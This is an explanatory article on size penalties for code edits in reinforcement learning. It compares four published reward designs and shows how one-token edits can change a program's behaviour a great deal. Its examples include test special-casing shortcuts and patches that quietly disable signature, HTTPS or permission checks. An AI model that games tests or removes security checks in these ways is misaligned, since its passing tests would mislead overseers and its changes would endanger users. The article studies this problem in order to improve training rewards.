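# Small Code Edits with Large Effects That Escape Size Penalties in Reinforcement Learning

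## What is a code size penalty, and why is it used?

A code size penalty lowers a coding model's training reward as the model's change to the code grows, or sets a hard limit on the size of that change. Trainers use it to stop models from rewriting more of a program than the task needs. Models often do this, which makes their work slow to check, and tests alone do little to discourage it. Trainers measure the size of a change by counting the characters, tokens or lines that differ. This count doesn't measure the effect on the program's behavior, which some very short edits alter a great deal.

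### Training a model on test results

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model in training is usually called the policy, because it acts as a rule for choosing what to write or do next. The policy receives a task, such as a faulty program, and proposes a change. A computer applies the change and runs the tests, which are small programs that call the code and compare its output with the right answer. The outcome determines a number called the reward. After several attempts at the same task, the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with higher rewards more likely and those with lower rewards less likely. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes using this process to train the model behind a commercial coding assistant. The model makes eight attempts per task, each attempt receives a reward of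 1 if it passes the validation checks and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm then updates the model.

With that kind of reward, two attempts that both pass get the same score, even if one changed a word and the other changed the whole file.

A toy example gives the vocabulary. This function should add up the first `n` prices in a list, but it stops one short:

```python
def total(prices, n):
    s = 0
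    for i in range(n - 1):
        s += prices[i]
    return s
```

The repair replaces `range(n - 1)` with `range(n)`. A diff lists the lines added and removed between two versions of a set of files, and this repair's diff has one of each. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It depends on the unit used. The repair has a distance of one in lines, two in tokens (the words and symbols of the programming language) because the minus sign and the 1 are deleted, and four in characters, including spaces.

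A task's reference fix, which some papers call the gold patch, is the known correct change. Either a developer wrote it, or it undoes a bug that someone planted in working code. Over-editing means changing more code than a correct fix requires. A model that replaces the whole body of the function above with `return sum(prices[:n])` has over-edited, even though many programmers would prefer the result.

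If the only test calls `total([2, 3, 4], 2)` and expects 5, a model can pass it by adding `if n == 2: return 5` at the top and leaving the bug alone. This is a shortcut, meaning an edit or action that makes the tests pass without doing the task. Reward hacking is the broader term for earning reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. Scoring by tests alone leaves room for reward hacking. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) notes that such scoring rewards a full rewrite, hard-coded outputs and a targeted fix equally.

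### How much models over-edit

Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, measured over-editing on 400 short Python problems, each with a working solution and tests. They planted one or two small faults in every solution: a flipped comparison, an off-by-one index, or an inverted condition. They kept a problem only if the altered program failed its tests. Because they had planted the faults, they knew the exact reference fix. Half of these fixes change a single token, and none changes more than two lines.

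One of the problems has an off-by-one error in a boundary, and changing one line is enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. The new code validated inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled curves, but the tests required none of this. Zhu and colleagues gave the same input to 20 models. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60. Since a small edit could solve the task, this variation comes from the models.

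The main measure is excess edit distance, which shows how much more a model changes a damaged program than the reference fix does. For both the model's repair and the reference fix, the token distance from the damaged program is divided by the length of the longer of the two programs being compared. The excess is the repair's value minus the reference fix's value. In a 100-token function whose reference fix substitutes one token, a repair that substitutes 21 tokens has an excess of 0.20. The average excess across 50 settings (models with and without extended reasoning) was 0.195.

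Models that were good at repairing bugs did not necessarily make small edits. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.5 passed 82% of the tasks with an excess of 0.299, while Claude Opus 4.7 passed 91% with an excess of 0.075. Both models now have successors, so the exact figures will become outdated. The *Precise Debugging Benchmark* separately supports the pattern. It measures precision, which is roughly the share of a model's edited lines that the repair needed. GPT-5.1-Codex passed the tests on 76% of the benchmark's single-line-bug tasks, but its precision was about 40%, even though it was instructed to make minimal edits.

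A large excess does not always mean an unnecessary edit. In a blind audit of 100 passing repairs with high excess, Zhu and colleagues judged 79 to contain unnecessary changes and 17 to be valid alternative fixes, with four unclear. A penalty based on this measure will therefore sometimes reduce the reward for a valid fix.

The simplest way to reduce over-editing is to ask the model to preserve the original code. The researchers added "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to a request that ended "Fix and complete my function". Average excess fell from 0.195 to 0.131, with a decrease in every one of the 50 settings. The share of tasks solved on the first attempt rose by 2.3 percentage points, and the added complexity of the code, a score for extra branching and nesting, dropped by 26.6%. A good part of over-editing is therefore default behavior that a short instruction can change,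 though two-thirds of the excess remained.

Asking can also make repairs less accurate. In *QiMeng-PRepair*, Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4 a similar instruction for repairing faulty programs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and the share of correct repairs fell from about 70% to 56%. Results like these are one reason to train the preference into the model.

### What happens when training rewards only correctness

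Training can also make the habit worse. Ke and colleagues trained models to repair Python and Verilog, rewarding only correctness, and tracked edit cost, which they define as the edit distance in lines divided by the number of lines in the buggy program. In the toy function above, the reference fix has an edit cost of 0.2 and the one-line rewrite has an edit cost of 0.8. As training went on, the repairs became more accurate and the edit cost rose above 0.6, or more than six line edits for every ten lines of the original.

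On Verilog, for example, correctness-only training raised the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's share of correct repairs from 57% to 68%, but the share that was both correct and no larger than the reference fix fell from 36.70% to 8.49%. This means that nearly two in three of its correct repairs were no larger than the reference fix before training, compared with about one in eight afterwards. The same model's drop on Python was smaller, from 61% to 47%.

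Ke and colleagues attribute the growth to models making large changes to reach a correct solution without locating the error. That seems plausible for programs this short, because rewriting them from scratch is a fairly reliable way to pass and the reward doesn't penalize it. It is less clear that the same pressure would apply in a large project, which no model can rewrite from scratch.

Rewriting a function to fix one bug can introduce another. In an example from Ke and colleagues, a function should round to the nearest integer, with halves going away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15. The buggy version has the calls for rounding up and rounding down swapped, on two lines. A model trained with an edit penalty swapped them back. The model trained on correctness alone replaced the function with a shorter one that rounds −14.5 to −14. The new function has a branch that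 rounds halves down, but it can never run because every number halfway between two integers already satisfies the condition before it. The rewrite removed the original code's correct separation of positive and negative numbers.

Adding a size term to the reward works as intended on tasks of this type. When Zhu and colleagues trained a small model for correctness only, its passing repairs had an average excess of 0.189. With the size term, the average excess fell to 0.050 and the share of tasks solved rose from 73.5% to 78.2%. The solve rate may have risen because every reference fix in their data is tiny by construction, so a preference for tiny edits steers the model towards the right answer. They found that a reward for small edits without the correctness term did nearly as well. Where the right fix is large, the same preference could steer the model away from it.

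Size terms are already used outside such experiments. *AiXapply* (2026) describes a deployed model that merges suggested edits into whole files. Its training reward penalizes changes to lines that should stay the same. *CROCODIL* (2026) scales its penalty to the size of the developer's own edit.

### The case for small changes

Software engineers preferred small changes long before language models began writing code. Google's *Small CLs*, a guide for programmers on preparing changes for review, says that 100 lines is usually a reasonable size and 1,000 is usually too large, and it lets reviewers reject a change for its size alone. A pull request is a proposed change that others review before it is added to the project. Harold's *In Praise of Small Pull Requests* argues that a small one fits between a reviewer's other tasks, is easier to undo if something breaks, and makes mistakes easier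 to spot. Harold asks whether a reviewer would notice a single condition that had "true" instead of "false" in a change across 40 files.

Smaller edits also seem to make model-written code easier to review. Zhu and colleagues had three experienced developers compare 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which model had written each one. When a majority of the developers agreed, they found the repair with the lower excess edit distance easier to review in 94.8% of cases.

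Evidence from working projects points the same way, but it is weaker. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, analysed 33,596 pull requests by coding agents and found that larger ones were less likely to be merged, even after adjusting for the agent and reviewer engagement. Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, used the same dataset and found a small to medium difference in size between merged and unmerged requests. One maintainer rejected a request with the comment "This is a LOT to review". These findings are associations, and according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), studies of this dataset disagree on whether the effect of size is positive or negative, depending on which agents and projects they include. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports that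 size correlates only weakly with time to merge and more strongly with the volume of comments and reviews, which is closer to the work that a penalty is meant to reduce.

Small patches are also correct more often, probably because easy bugs tend to have short fixes. In tests of the repair system *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), patches of one to four lines solved the task 81.7% of the time, while patches of more than 100 lines solved it 41.7% of the time. Patch size no longer had a significant effect once the analysis adjusted for task difficulty.

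The other main argument for the penalty is that needless edits can cause regressions, in which something that worked before a change fails after it. Tests cover only some of a program's behaviour, and each needless edit could change the rest. In the toy function, if `n` is larger than the number of prices, the loop with its reference fix, `range(n)`, stops with an error, while `sum(prices[:n])` adds up the available prices without raising an error. Both return the same result in a test with an ordinary `n`, such as 2 for a list of three prices.

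Regressions are common in agents' work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, chains of 20 successive requests on real projects. The agents broke a previously passing test in 23 to 43% of the chains, but Cuadron and Gupta did not relate the breakages to the size of the edits. The closest evidence on that link comes from Zhu and colleagues, who had GPT-5.5 label the 530 most heavily over-edited of the passing repairs. It marked 35% as changing the function's outputs, side effects or handling of inputs. Other models agreed only moderately on that label, so the figure is rough.

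Speed is a smaller benefit. A coding assistant can use the existing code as a draft of its answer and check many tokens at once, which saves time when most of the draft is kept. Ke and colleagues measured output up to 15% faster from models trained with an edit penalty, and up to 35% slower from models trained only for correctness.

### Changed text and changed behaviour

A low count does not itself produce these benefits. Google tells programmers that a small change is a focused one, and that smallness "is not a simplistic function on line count". People who rely on a program care about an edit's behavioural effect, meaning how much it changes the program's outputs and side effects across the inputs the program may receive. A longer edit has more places to go wrong, so the amount of changed text is often a fair proxy for this effect, but renaming a variable throughout a long file changes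 hundreds of tokens without changing the program's behaviour.

Harold's reversed condition is the opposite case. In a small pull request a reviewer will probably catch it, because there is little else to read. An automated reward has only the tests and the count to go on, and by the count a reversal is about as cheap as an edit can be. Suppose that a payment service has a setting that makes it reject unsigned orders, and that a model's entire diff is this:

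```diff
- REQUIRE_SIGNATURE = True
+ REQUIRE_SIGNATURE = False
```

The edit distance is one token, and the service now accepts payment orders that nobody has signed.

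## How do current penalties measure a change?

To turn an edit distance into a penalty, a reward designer has to choose what to compare the distance with, how much to deduct for it, and whether to penalize failed attempts for their size too. Four rewards published in 2026 differ in these choices.

An example makes them easier to compare. Suppose that a function of 40 lines and 300 tokens returns the surcharge or discount on electricity for a given month and hour. It has the wrong dates for the seasons, and the reference fix substitutes 45 tokens on six lines, which comes to 180 characters. Only one test fails. It asks for the adjustment at 11 p.m. in November and expects −10. A model can pass it by inserting two lines at the top of the function:

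```python
if month == 11 and hour == 23:
    return -10
```

This is special-casing, which means adding a condition that treats particular inputs, usually the tested ones, differently. The seasons are still wrong for all other hours. The insertion is 12 tokens long, or 40 characters without indentation.

### Distance beyond the reference fix

Zhu and colleagues score a repair by how much more it changes than the reference fix does. If C is the damaged program, G the program after the reference fix, and M the model's repair, the reward is

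$$r(M) = \begin{cases} 0.1 - e(M) & \text{if } M \text{ passes the tests} \\ -0.2 & \text{if } M \text{ fails them or does not parse} \end{cases}$$

$$e(M) = d(M, C) - d(G, C)$$

Here e is the excess edit distance that the researchers also used to measure over-editing, and d is the token distance divided by the longer program's length. They compare only function bodies, after removing comments and formatting differences.

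A passing repair of the same size as the reference fix gets 0.1. At an excess of 0.3, a passing repair gets −0.2, the same as a failure, and with any larger excess it scores lower than a failure. Some well-known models would often have exceeded 0.3. On the researchers' benchmark, the passing repairs of GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had an average excess of 0.438.

The excess can be negative. In the electricity example, the reference fix has a distance of 45/300, or 0.150. The shortcut lengthens the function to 312 tokens, so its distance is 12/312, or 0.038, and its excess is −0.112. Negative values also occur in practice. When Zhu and colleagues tested their trained models on unfamiliar kinds of bug, 8.5% of the passing repairs changed fewer tokens than the reference fix. Some of these may be neater fixes and others may only satisfy the tests, but the 8.5% figure doesn't distinguish between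 them.

The researchers used this reward to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 4,141 short programs with one to ten planted faults each. The model made 16 attempts at each program. They tested it on 20 kinds of fault that were absent from training, such as swapping `min` with `max` or `break` with `continue`. The 78.2% solve rate and 0.050 excess mentioned earlier come from this test. Results on the kinds of fault used in training were almost the same (80.2% and 0.046).

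A copy of the model trained to reproduce reference fixes did not generalise in this way. It solved 93.2% of the tasks with familiar faults but 45.8% of those with unfamiliar ones. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, dropped from 32.6% to 17.7%, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning scored 33.2%. The closest competitor was direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of answers, in this case the smallest and largest passing repairs of the same program. It solved 78.7% of the out-of-domain tasks, slightly more than reinforcement learning, but its average excess was 0.092. The advantage of reinforcement learning over this method is therefore in edit size and general ability.

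Zhu and colleagues also trained the model with parts of the reward missing or added. These are the results on unfamiliar faults:

| Reward | Tasks solved | Average excess | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 73.5% | 0.189 | 0.677 |
| Small edits only | 77.5% | 0.070 | 0.284 |
| Edit distance plus complexity | 77.0% | 0.151 | 0.769 |
| Correctness and small edits | 78.2% | 0.050 | 0.185 |

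In the third row, adding a complexity term to the reward unexpectedly produced more complex repairs than using no size term. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the complexity score is too coarse for such local bugs. Many one-token repairs don't change the score at all, so it provides little training signal, but that doesn't explain why complexity rose.

The preference for small edits seems easy to teach. The researchers froze the model and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights. With the largest adapter they tried, the model solved 79.7% of the tasks with an excess of 0.051. They take this as a sign that the model learns a style rather than a new skill.

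The editing style also transfers somewhat to real bugs. The evaluation used bugs from Defects4J, a collection from Java projects, and included only those confined to one method. Training reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's average repair from 51.9 edited tokens to 35.3, while its pass rate went from 7.4% to 7.0%. For a 14-billion-parameter model, the average repair went from 40.3 edited tokens to 34.5 and the pass rate from 14.9% to 14.5%. The edit sizes describe only the few bugs that these models could fix.

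### Size relative to the developer's edit

*CROCODIL* starts from a different complaint, that models change more code when another model wrote it. Its experiments compared four open-weight models' edits to their own code with their edits to other models' code. In 14 of 16 pairings the edits to the other model's code were larger. The reward meant to correct this multiplies a similarity score by an execution score:

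$$R = R_{\text{sim}} \times R_{\text{exec}}, \qquad R_{\text{sim}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.33\,\dfrac{D_m}{D_h}}, \qquad D = (c + 1)(l + 1)$$

In the definition of D, c is the number of characters changed and l the number of lines changed. D<sub>m</sub> is this product for the model's edit, and D<sub>h</sub> is the product for the edit that a human developer made in the original project. The constant 0.33 sets how steeply the score falls. The execution score is

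$$R_{\text{exec}} = 0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{pre}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{post}}$$

where b is 1 if the code compiles and 0 if it doesn't, p<sub>pre</sub> is the share of previously passing tests that still pass, and p<sub>post</sub> is the share of previously failing tests that now pass.

An edit as large as the developer's keeps 1/1.33, or 75%, of its execution score. Because D multiplies characters by lines, an edit with twice as many of both as the developer's has nearly four times the D and keeps about 43%. An edit with ten times as many of both keeps about 3%.

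Because the execution score is multiplied by the similarity score, size also affects the reward for failed attempts. An edit that compiles but fails every test has an execution score of 0.2, which the similarity score then reduces. Zhu and colleagues' reward gives every failed attempt −0.2, whatever its size.

If the developer's edit in the electricity example is the reference fix, its D is 181 × 7, or 1,267. The shortcut's D is 41 × 3, or 123, about 10% of the developer's. The shortcut has 23% as many characters as the fix and 43% as many lines, so multiplying the two counts makes it look much smaller than either count would alone.

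Dividing by the developer's edit gives the model room for about 50 lines on a task that took the developer 50 lines. This allowance is only an estimate, because D<sub>h</sub> comes from the developer's own version of the function, while the model in training edits a version that another model wrote. The two versions may need changes of different sizes.

Each task covers a single function of 20 to 200 lines from a project in Rust, a programming language. Helper functions that the model adds count towards its edit. A standard formatter lays out both versions in the same way, and the count excludes comments and blank lines.

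Olmo 3 7B, the open-weight model that made the largest edits in the comparison, trained with this reward on 355 tasks. On projects it had not seen, its average edit distance in characters fell by 41 to 51% on code by each of the four open-weight models. Strictly instructing the model in the prompt to change only what was necessary had much less effect, and on code by GPT-OSS 20B it raised the average from 414 characters to 446. Training mostly increased the share of edits that passed every test. That share rose from 12.4% to 20.9% on code by Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, and fell only on Olmo's own code, from 24.1% to 20.3%.

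The halving should be interpreted with care because the trained model returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged. A fairer comparison uses only the tasks that Olmo solved both before and after training. On those tasks, the average distance fell by 20% on code by Qwen3.5 35B and by 33% on code by GPT-OSS 20B, but rose by 2% on code by Olmo 3.1 32B. Much of the halving therefore comes from tasks that Olmo failed before training, after training, or both.

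### Position among other correct attempts

Both of these rewards need a known correct edit to compare with. Ke and colleagues avoid that by comparing a model's attempts with each other. Their method, EA-GRPO, modifies Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common training algorithm that judges each attempt against the average of its group. For attempt i, the reward is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 - T\,\beta\,P_i & \text{if attempt } i \text{ is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad P_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{D_i - \mu}{s}\right)$$

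D<sub>i</sub> is the edit cost, in line edits per line of the buggy program. μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the edit cost among the group's correct attempts. The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and an attempt with average edit cost gets 0.5. β sets the strength of the penalty. T is 1 when the share of correct attempts in the group reaches a threshold α, and 0 otherwise.

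The switch is meant to let the model learn to fix bugs before it has to keep its edits small. In the best Python run, α was 0.8 and β was 0.05. Each group had eight attempts, so the penalty applied only when at least seven were correct.

A deduction of at most 0.05 has a strong effect, probably because of how the training algorithm normalizes rewards. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts are correct, their rewards differ only because of size, and the division scales those differences up to a standard deviation of 1.

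The subtraction and division inside P<sub>i</sub> also leave the penalty with no fixed standard for a large edit. Three correct repairs with edit costs of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06 receive exactly the same penalties as three with costs of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. In the electricity example, the reference fix has an edit cost of 6/40, or 0.15, and the shortcut has a cost of 2/40, or 0.05. The penalty on either depends on the other correct attempts in the group.

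The method worked as intended. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, the share of Verilog repairs that were correct and no larger than the reference fix rose from 36.7% to 68.1%, whereas it had collapsed under correctness-only training. Since 68.7% of repairs were correct, almost every correct repair was now no larger than the reference. On Python, the share of repairs that were both correct and small rose from 60.7% to 81.6%, and the share that were correct rose from 86.3% to 91.2%.

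Ke and colleagues also tested models on the language they had not been trained on. Training on Python with a reward for correctness alone reduced the share of correct Verilog repairs from 57.1% to 48.8%. With the edit penalty, correctness held steady and more of the repairs were small.

The switch seems to have little effect. When Ke and colleagues set α to 0, which applies the penalty to every correct attempt, 90.7% of Python repairs were correct, less than half a point below the result with the switch. That gap is less than one problem in the 164-problem test set. Raising the penalty's strength, β, from 0.05 to 0.25 had a larger effect. It reduced the share of correct repairs from 91.2% to 88.8%, and the share that were both correct and small from 81.6% to 77.9%.

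The 3-billion-parameter model's share of correct Python repairs on a single attempt rose from 53.8% to 79.1%. With ten attempts per problem, however, correctness-only training raised the share of problems solved from 86.5% to 88.4%, while this training lowered it to 81.1%. The model's attempts had probably become more alike, so extra attempts added little.

### A capped charge inside a learned reward

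The remaining reward works on whole projects. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BOOSTAPR*, trained a model to write patches for real issues from GitHub, a site where developers share code. They first collected four candidate patches for each issue, ran the tests, and gave each patch a target score:

$$r^*(x, y) = w_{\text{apply}}\,r_{\text{apply}} + w_{\text{test}}\,r_{\text{test}} - \gamma\,\min\big(\eta\,|\Delta(y)|,\; r_{\max}\big)$$

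In this formula, x is the issue and y is the patch. The term r<sub>apply</sub> is 1 if the patch can be applied to the project's files and 0 if it can't, r<sub>test</sub> is the share of tests that pass, and the two w's are their weights. |Δ(y)| is the size of the diff, η is the penalty per unit of size, r<sub>max</sub> is the cap on that penalty, and γ is the weight of the size penalty as a whole.

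The penalty grows linearly with the size of the change until it reaches the cap. If the cap corresponds to 200 lines, a patch of 300 lines and one of 3,000 receive the same penalty. The penalty applies whether or not the patch works. It is not measured against a reference fix, so the model loses more reward on a task that needs a large change than on one that needs a small change, even when it does both perfectly.

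Li and colleagues don't specify the unit of size or the values of η, r<sub>max</sub> and γ. If the unit is a line of the diff, the reference fix in the electricity example has a size of 12, because a diff shows each replaced line as one removed and one added. The shortcut only adds lines, so its size is 2.

Li and colleagues used the targets to train a reward model, a second language model that predicts a patch's score from the diff, without the issue description. In the last stage of training, the policy's reward is this prediction rather than the score itself, with deductions for badly formatted diffs, and a third model distributes the reward over the edited lines. The size penalty therefore affects the policy only as far as the reward model has learned to reproduce it. On patches it wasn't trained on, the reward model ranked pairs in the right order 82.4% of the time, but that figure combines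 test results and size.

The original model resolved 17.8% of the 500 Python issues in SWE-bench Verified, and the trained system resolved 40.7%. On Defects4J, a Java benchmark, the rate rose from 11.3% to 24.8%, although the training data contained no Java. Li and colleagues report neither the size of the patches nor a run without the size penalty, so it is impossible to tell whether the penalty had any effect.

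### The rules side by side

| | Zhu and colleagues | *CROCODIL* | Ke and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tokens | Characters × lines | Lines | Unspecified |
| Baseline | Reference fix | Developer's edit | Other correct attempts | None |
| Normalisation | Token count of the longer program | Division by the developer's edit | Line count of the buggy program, then the group's mean and standard deviation | None; fixed rate up to a cap |
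| Scope | One function | One function and any added helpers | One function or short program | Diff of the whole repository |
| Removed before counting | Comments, formatting | Comments, blank lines, formatting | Comments and formatting in evaluation; unspecified for training | Unspecified |
| Does a failing edit pay for its size? | No, always −0.2 | Yes | No, always 0 | Yes |
| Size of the reference fix in the example | 0.150 (excess 0) | 1,267 (ratio 1) | 0.15 | 12, if in diff lines |
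| Size of the shortcut | 0.038 (excess −0.112) | 123 (ratio 0.10) | 0.05 | 2, if in diff lines |

The shortcut is between a tenth and a third of the size of the fix, depending on the rule used to measure them.

There is some disagreement over which unit to count. Ke and colleagues count lines because developers review changes line by line, and because they think token counts understate an edit's effect. Changing `a = b` to `a = c`, they point out, replaces only one token in three but completely changes the assignment. Counting lines doesn't solve this problem, because every edit confined to one line gets the same penalty. Turning off the signature check is penalized no more than correcting a spelling mistake in an error message.

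In the experiments so far, the unit used to measure a change has made little difference to which training method looks best. Ke and colleagues repeated their Verilog evaluation with tokens and got the same ranking of methods. Zhu and colleagues repeated theirs with lines, and again by comparing syntax trees, which represent the grammatical structure of code. Both gave the same ranking as tokens, with a correlation of about 0.91 across individual repairs. Zhu and colleagues rejected CodeBLEU, a score based partly on overlapping sequences of words, because it could rate a repair that rewrote whole statements as smaller than one that renamed a few variables. All these checks compare one measure of the program's text or structure with another, so they do not show whether any of the measures tracks a change's effect on behaviour.

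A hard limit is simpler than a graded penalty. It rejects any change above a certain number of lines or files and treats everything below it alike. Zhu and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to stay within three lines, but they didn't enforce the limit or train the model on it. The model's average excess fell from 0.123 to 0.024, the lowest of the five prompts they compared. It solved 79.3% of the tasks, about the same as with no instruction about size (79.0%) and slightly fewer than when they told it to locate the bug before fixing it (81.3%).

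No reference fix in that benchmark changes more than two lines, so the budget never ruled out the right answer. In the electricity example, a three-line limit would rule out the six-line fix but allow the two-line shortcut, and a one-file limit would allow both.

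## How can one changed line alter a whole program?

One line can alter a whole program because other code depends on it. The effect depends on how often the line runs, what uses its result, and whether it decides which other code runs.

### Why size sets no limit on effect

Take any two programs, however different, and put them behind a switch:

```python
USE_A = True

if USE_A:
    run_program_a()
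else:
    run_program_b()
```

Suppose a file contains two programs and a condition that selects which one runs. Changing that condition from `True` to `False` is a one-token edit, but it replaces all of the first program's behaviour with the second's. Because the two programs can differ without limit, no formula can convert edit distance into an upper limit on behavioural effect.

Working programs rarely contain a switch this drastic, but many of their lines have a similar, weaker effect. In half of Zhu and colleagues' test problems, the working program differs from the faulty one by a single token.

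A mistake in one line is repeated every time the line runs, so a one-cent error in the function that prices every order costs more than the same error in a report that runs once a year. The mistake also affects other code that uses the line's result. If a function returns the wrong time zone for a customer, the reminders, invoices and delivery slots that use it are wrong too, although nobody edited them. According to *Tracking Code Bug Fix Ripple Effect* (2022), changes that involve dependencies are more likely to have such ripple effects.

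A line that decides which other code runs can have an even less predictable effect. *TraceJIT* (Morita, Kashiwa et al., 2024) gives a small example. A function subtracts 1 from its input, then squares the result if it is at most 4; otherwise, it doubles the result and subtracts 1. The edit changes `i--`, which subtracts 1, to `i++`, which adds 1. An input of 4 now becomes 5 instead of 3, so the program takes the other path, and seven unedited lines start or stop running. The example's only test still passes, because 3 × 3 and 2 × 5 − 1 are both 9. But for an input of 3, the answer changes from 4 to 16.

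Morita and colleagues also looked for this effect in 5,373 commits, or recorded changes, to two Java libraries, Apache Commons Lang and Apache Commons Math. They ran the tests before and after each commit and counted the unedited lines that started or stopped running. This count had little or no correlation with the number of lines the developer added or deleted.

That is fairly direct evidence that the size of a change is a poor guide to how much other code it affects. It is weaker evidence about harm, because changes are often meant to make different code run. In Math, commits that later turned out to be defective affected a median of 117 unedited lines, while sound ones affected 201. The count also covers only code that the tests run, and excludes any test that failed before or after the commit.

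### A default with many callers

A default is the value that a function uses when the code calling it doesn't supply one. Suppose that an online shop has this function:

```python
def list_orders(customer, include_cancelled=False):
    ...
```

The shop's refund page should show cancelled orders, but it doesn't. A developer would probably change the page's call from `list_orders(c)` to `list_orders(c, include_cancelled=True)`. A policy can also pass the page's test by changing the parameter's default to `True`.

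Suppose also that 60 places in the shop's code call the function and 12 of them supply their own value. The other 48 rely on the default and together make 30,000 calls a day, 200 of them from the refund page.

| | Changing the refund page's call | Changing the default |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 1 | 1 |
| Tokens changed | 4 | 1 |
| Characters changed | 24 | 4 |
| Places in the code affected | 1 | 48 |
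| Calls affected per day | 200 | 30,000 |

The new default affects 150 times as many calls as the other edit, yet it is smaller in tokens and characters and the same size in lines. Cancelled orders now appear in sales totals, packing lists and invoices. Some calls still give the right answer because many customers have never cancelled an order, but all 30,000 calls now follow a rule that nobody requested.

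When two edits both complete the task, the narrower one is often longer because it needs extra code to specify the case it applies to. A penalty on length then favours the broader edit.

The one-token edit would be right if the shop had asked to see cancelled orders everywhere. The diff would be exactly the same.

### Other small edits with wide effects

The table gives invented examples of several other kinds of edit. Each kind also has legitimate uses, so a trainer can't simply forbid it.

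| Edit | Example | Counted size | What changes for users | Legitimate edit that looks the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped flag | `SEND_ALERTS = True` becomes `False` | 1 line, 1 token | Nobody hears about suspicious logins | Switching off alerts that another system now sends |
| Changed threshold | `MAX_LOGIN_ATTEMPTS = 5` becomes `5000` | 1 line, 1 token | Attackers get 1,000 times as many guesses at a password | Raising a limit that locks out people who mistype |
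| Deleted check | `if not user.can_edit(doc):` and `raise PermissionError` disappear | 2 lines, 11 tokens | Anyone can edit any document | Removing a check that an earlier step already makes |
| Early return | `return` appears at the top of `send_receipt(order)` | 1 line, 1 token | Customers get no receipts | Retiring a function after another service takes over |
| Ignored exception | `raise` becomes `pass` in an error handler | 1 line, 1 token | The page says "Saved" when saving failed | Ignoring an error that doesn't matter, such as failing to delete a file that is already gone |
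| Changed dependency version | `webtools==4.2` becomes `webtools==3.9` | 1 line, 1 version number | Security flaws that version 4 fixed come back | Going back to an older version because the new one crashes |

Flags have large effects by design, because developers add them to turn part of a program on or off without rewriting it. Changing a threshold can also have a large effect, but the effect depends on the inputs. Raising the limit on failed login attempts changes nothing for someone who types the right password, so a test that logs in normally passes with either value.

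A deleted permission or validation check is hard to notice because the check matters only when somebody sends a request that the program should refuse. Tests that send only acceptable requests pass with or without it.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) found patches that drop a check in data for training coding models. One patch changed an OAuth token endpoint, the part of a web service that issues the credentials other programs use to act for a user. The patch passed its tests but dropped the checks that a request is encrypted with HTTPS and that its signature uses an accepted method. Without the HTTPS check, the endpoint can handle credentials over a connection that others can read.

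Another patch mishandled a cookie, a piece of data that a browser stores and sends back to a website. The patched code set the cookie for every subdomain, even though the setting `wild_domain=False` should have prevented this. If such a cookie keeps a user logged in, anyone who runs one of the subdomains can collect it and pose as the user.

Language models, not people, judged these patches to be wrong, and Rajan doesn't report how long they were. The patches are evidence that tests can miss the removal of a check, but not that a size penalty causes models to remove one.

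Putting `return` at the top of a 500-line function stops all 500 lines from running. Deleting those lines would have the same effect, but it would count as 500 changed lines instead of one.

An exception is the signal a program raises when something goes wrong. Unless some code handles it, the program stops with an error. In the table's example, the handler already exists, and changing `raise` to `pass`, which does nothing, lets the program continue as if the work had succeeded. The user discovers the failure only later, when the document is missing. Adding a new handler is a larger edit because it requires three extra lines (`try:`, `except Exception:` and `pass`) and indenting the code inside `try`, which changes each of its lines unless the counter ignores spacing.

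A dependency is a package that the program uses but somebody else maintains. The program's own files usually contain only the package's name and version number. When the version number changes, the installer replaces the whole package, which may contain many thousands of lines, but the project's diff shows one changed line. Developers update dependencies all the time, so such a diff looks ordinary.

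### Failures that began with a small change

In February 2014 Apple released an urgent update for iPhones and iPads. The fix, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 7.0.6*, consisted of "restoring missing validation steps" for secure connections. ImperialViolet's *Apple's SSL/TLS bug* (2014) traces the fault to one duplicated line. In simplified form, the code looked like this:

```c
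if (add_to_hash(params) != 0)
    goto fail;
    goto fail;
if (check_signature() != 0)
    goto fail;
```

Each step should jump to the end of the function if it fails. In C, an `if` without braces controls only the next statement, so the first `goto fail` runs only after an error, but the second always runs, even though it is indented as if it were part of the `if`. This skips the signature check, and because nothing has failed so far, the function returns a success code. An attacker on the network could present a website's real certificate without having the private key that proves ownership of it.

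The extra line has three tokens and is identical to the correct lines around it. It affected most software on Apple's systems, though not Chrome or Firefox, which used other code for secure connections. Honest websites still worked normally. A test could have caught the fault, but ImperialViolet points out that the test would have needed a separate implementation of the protocol that could send deliberately invalid messages.

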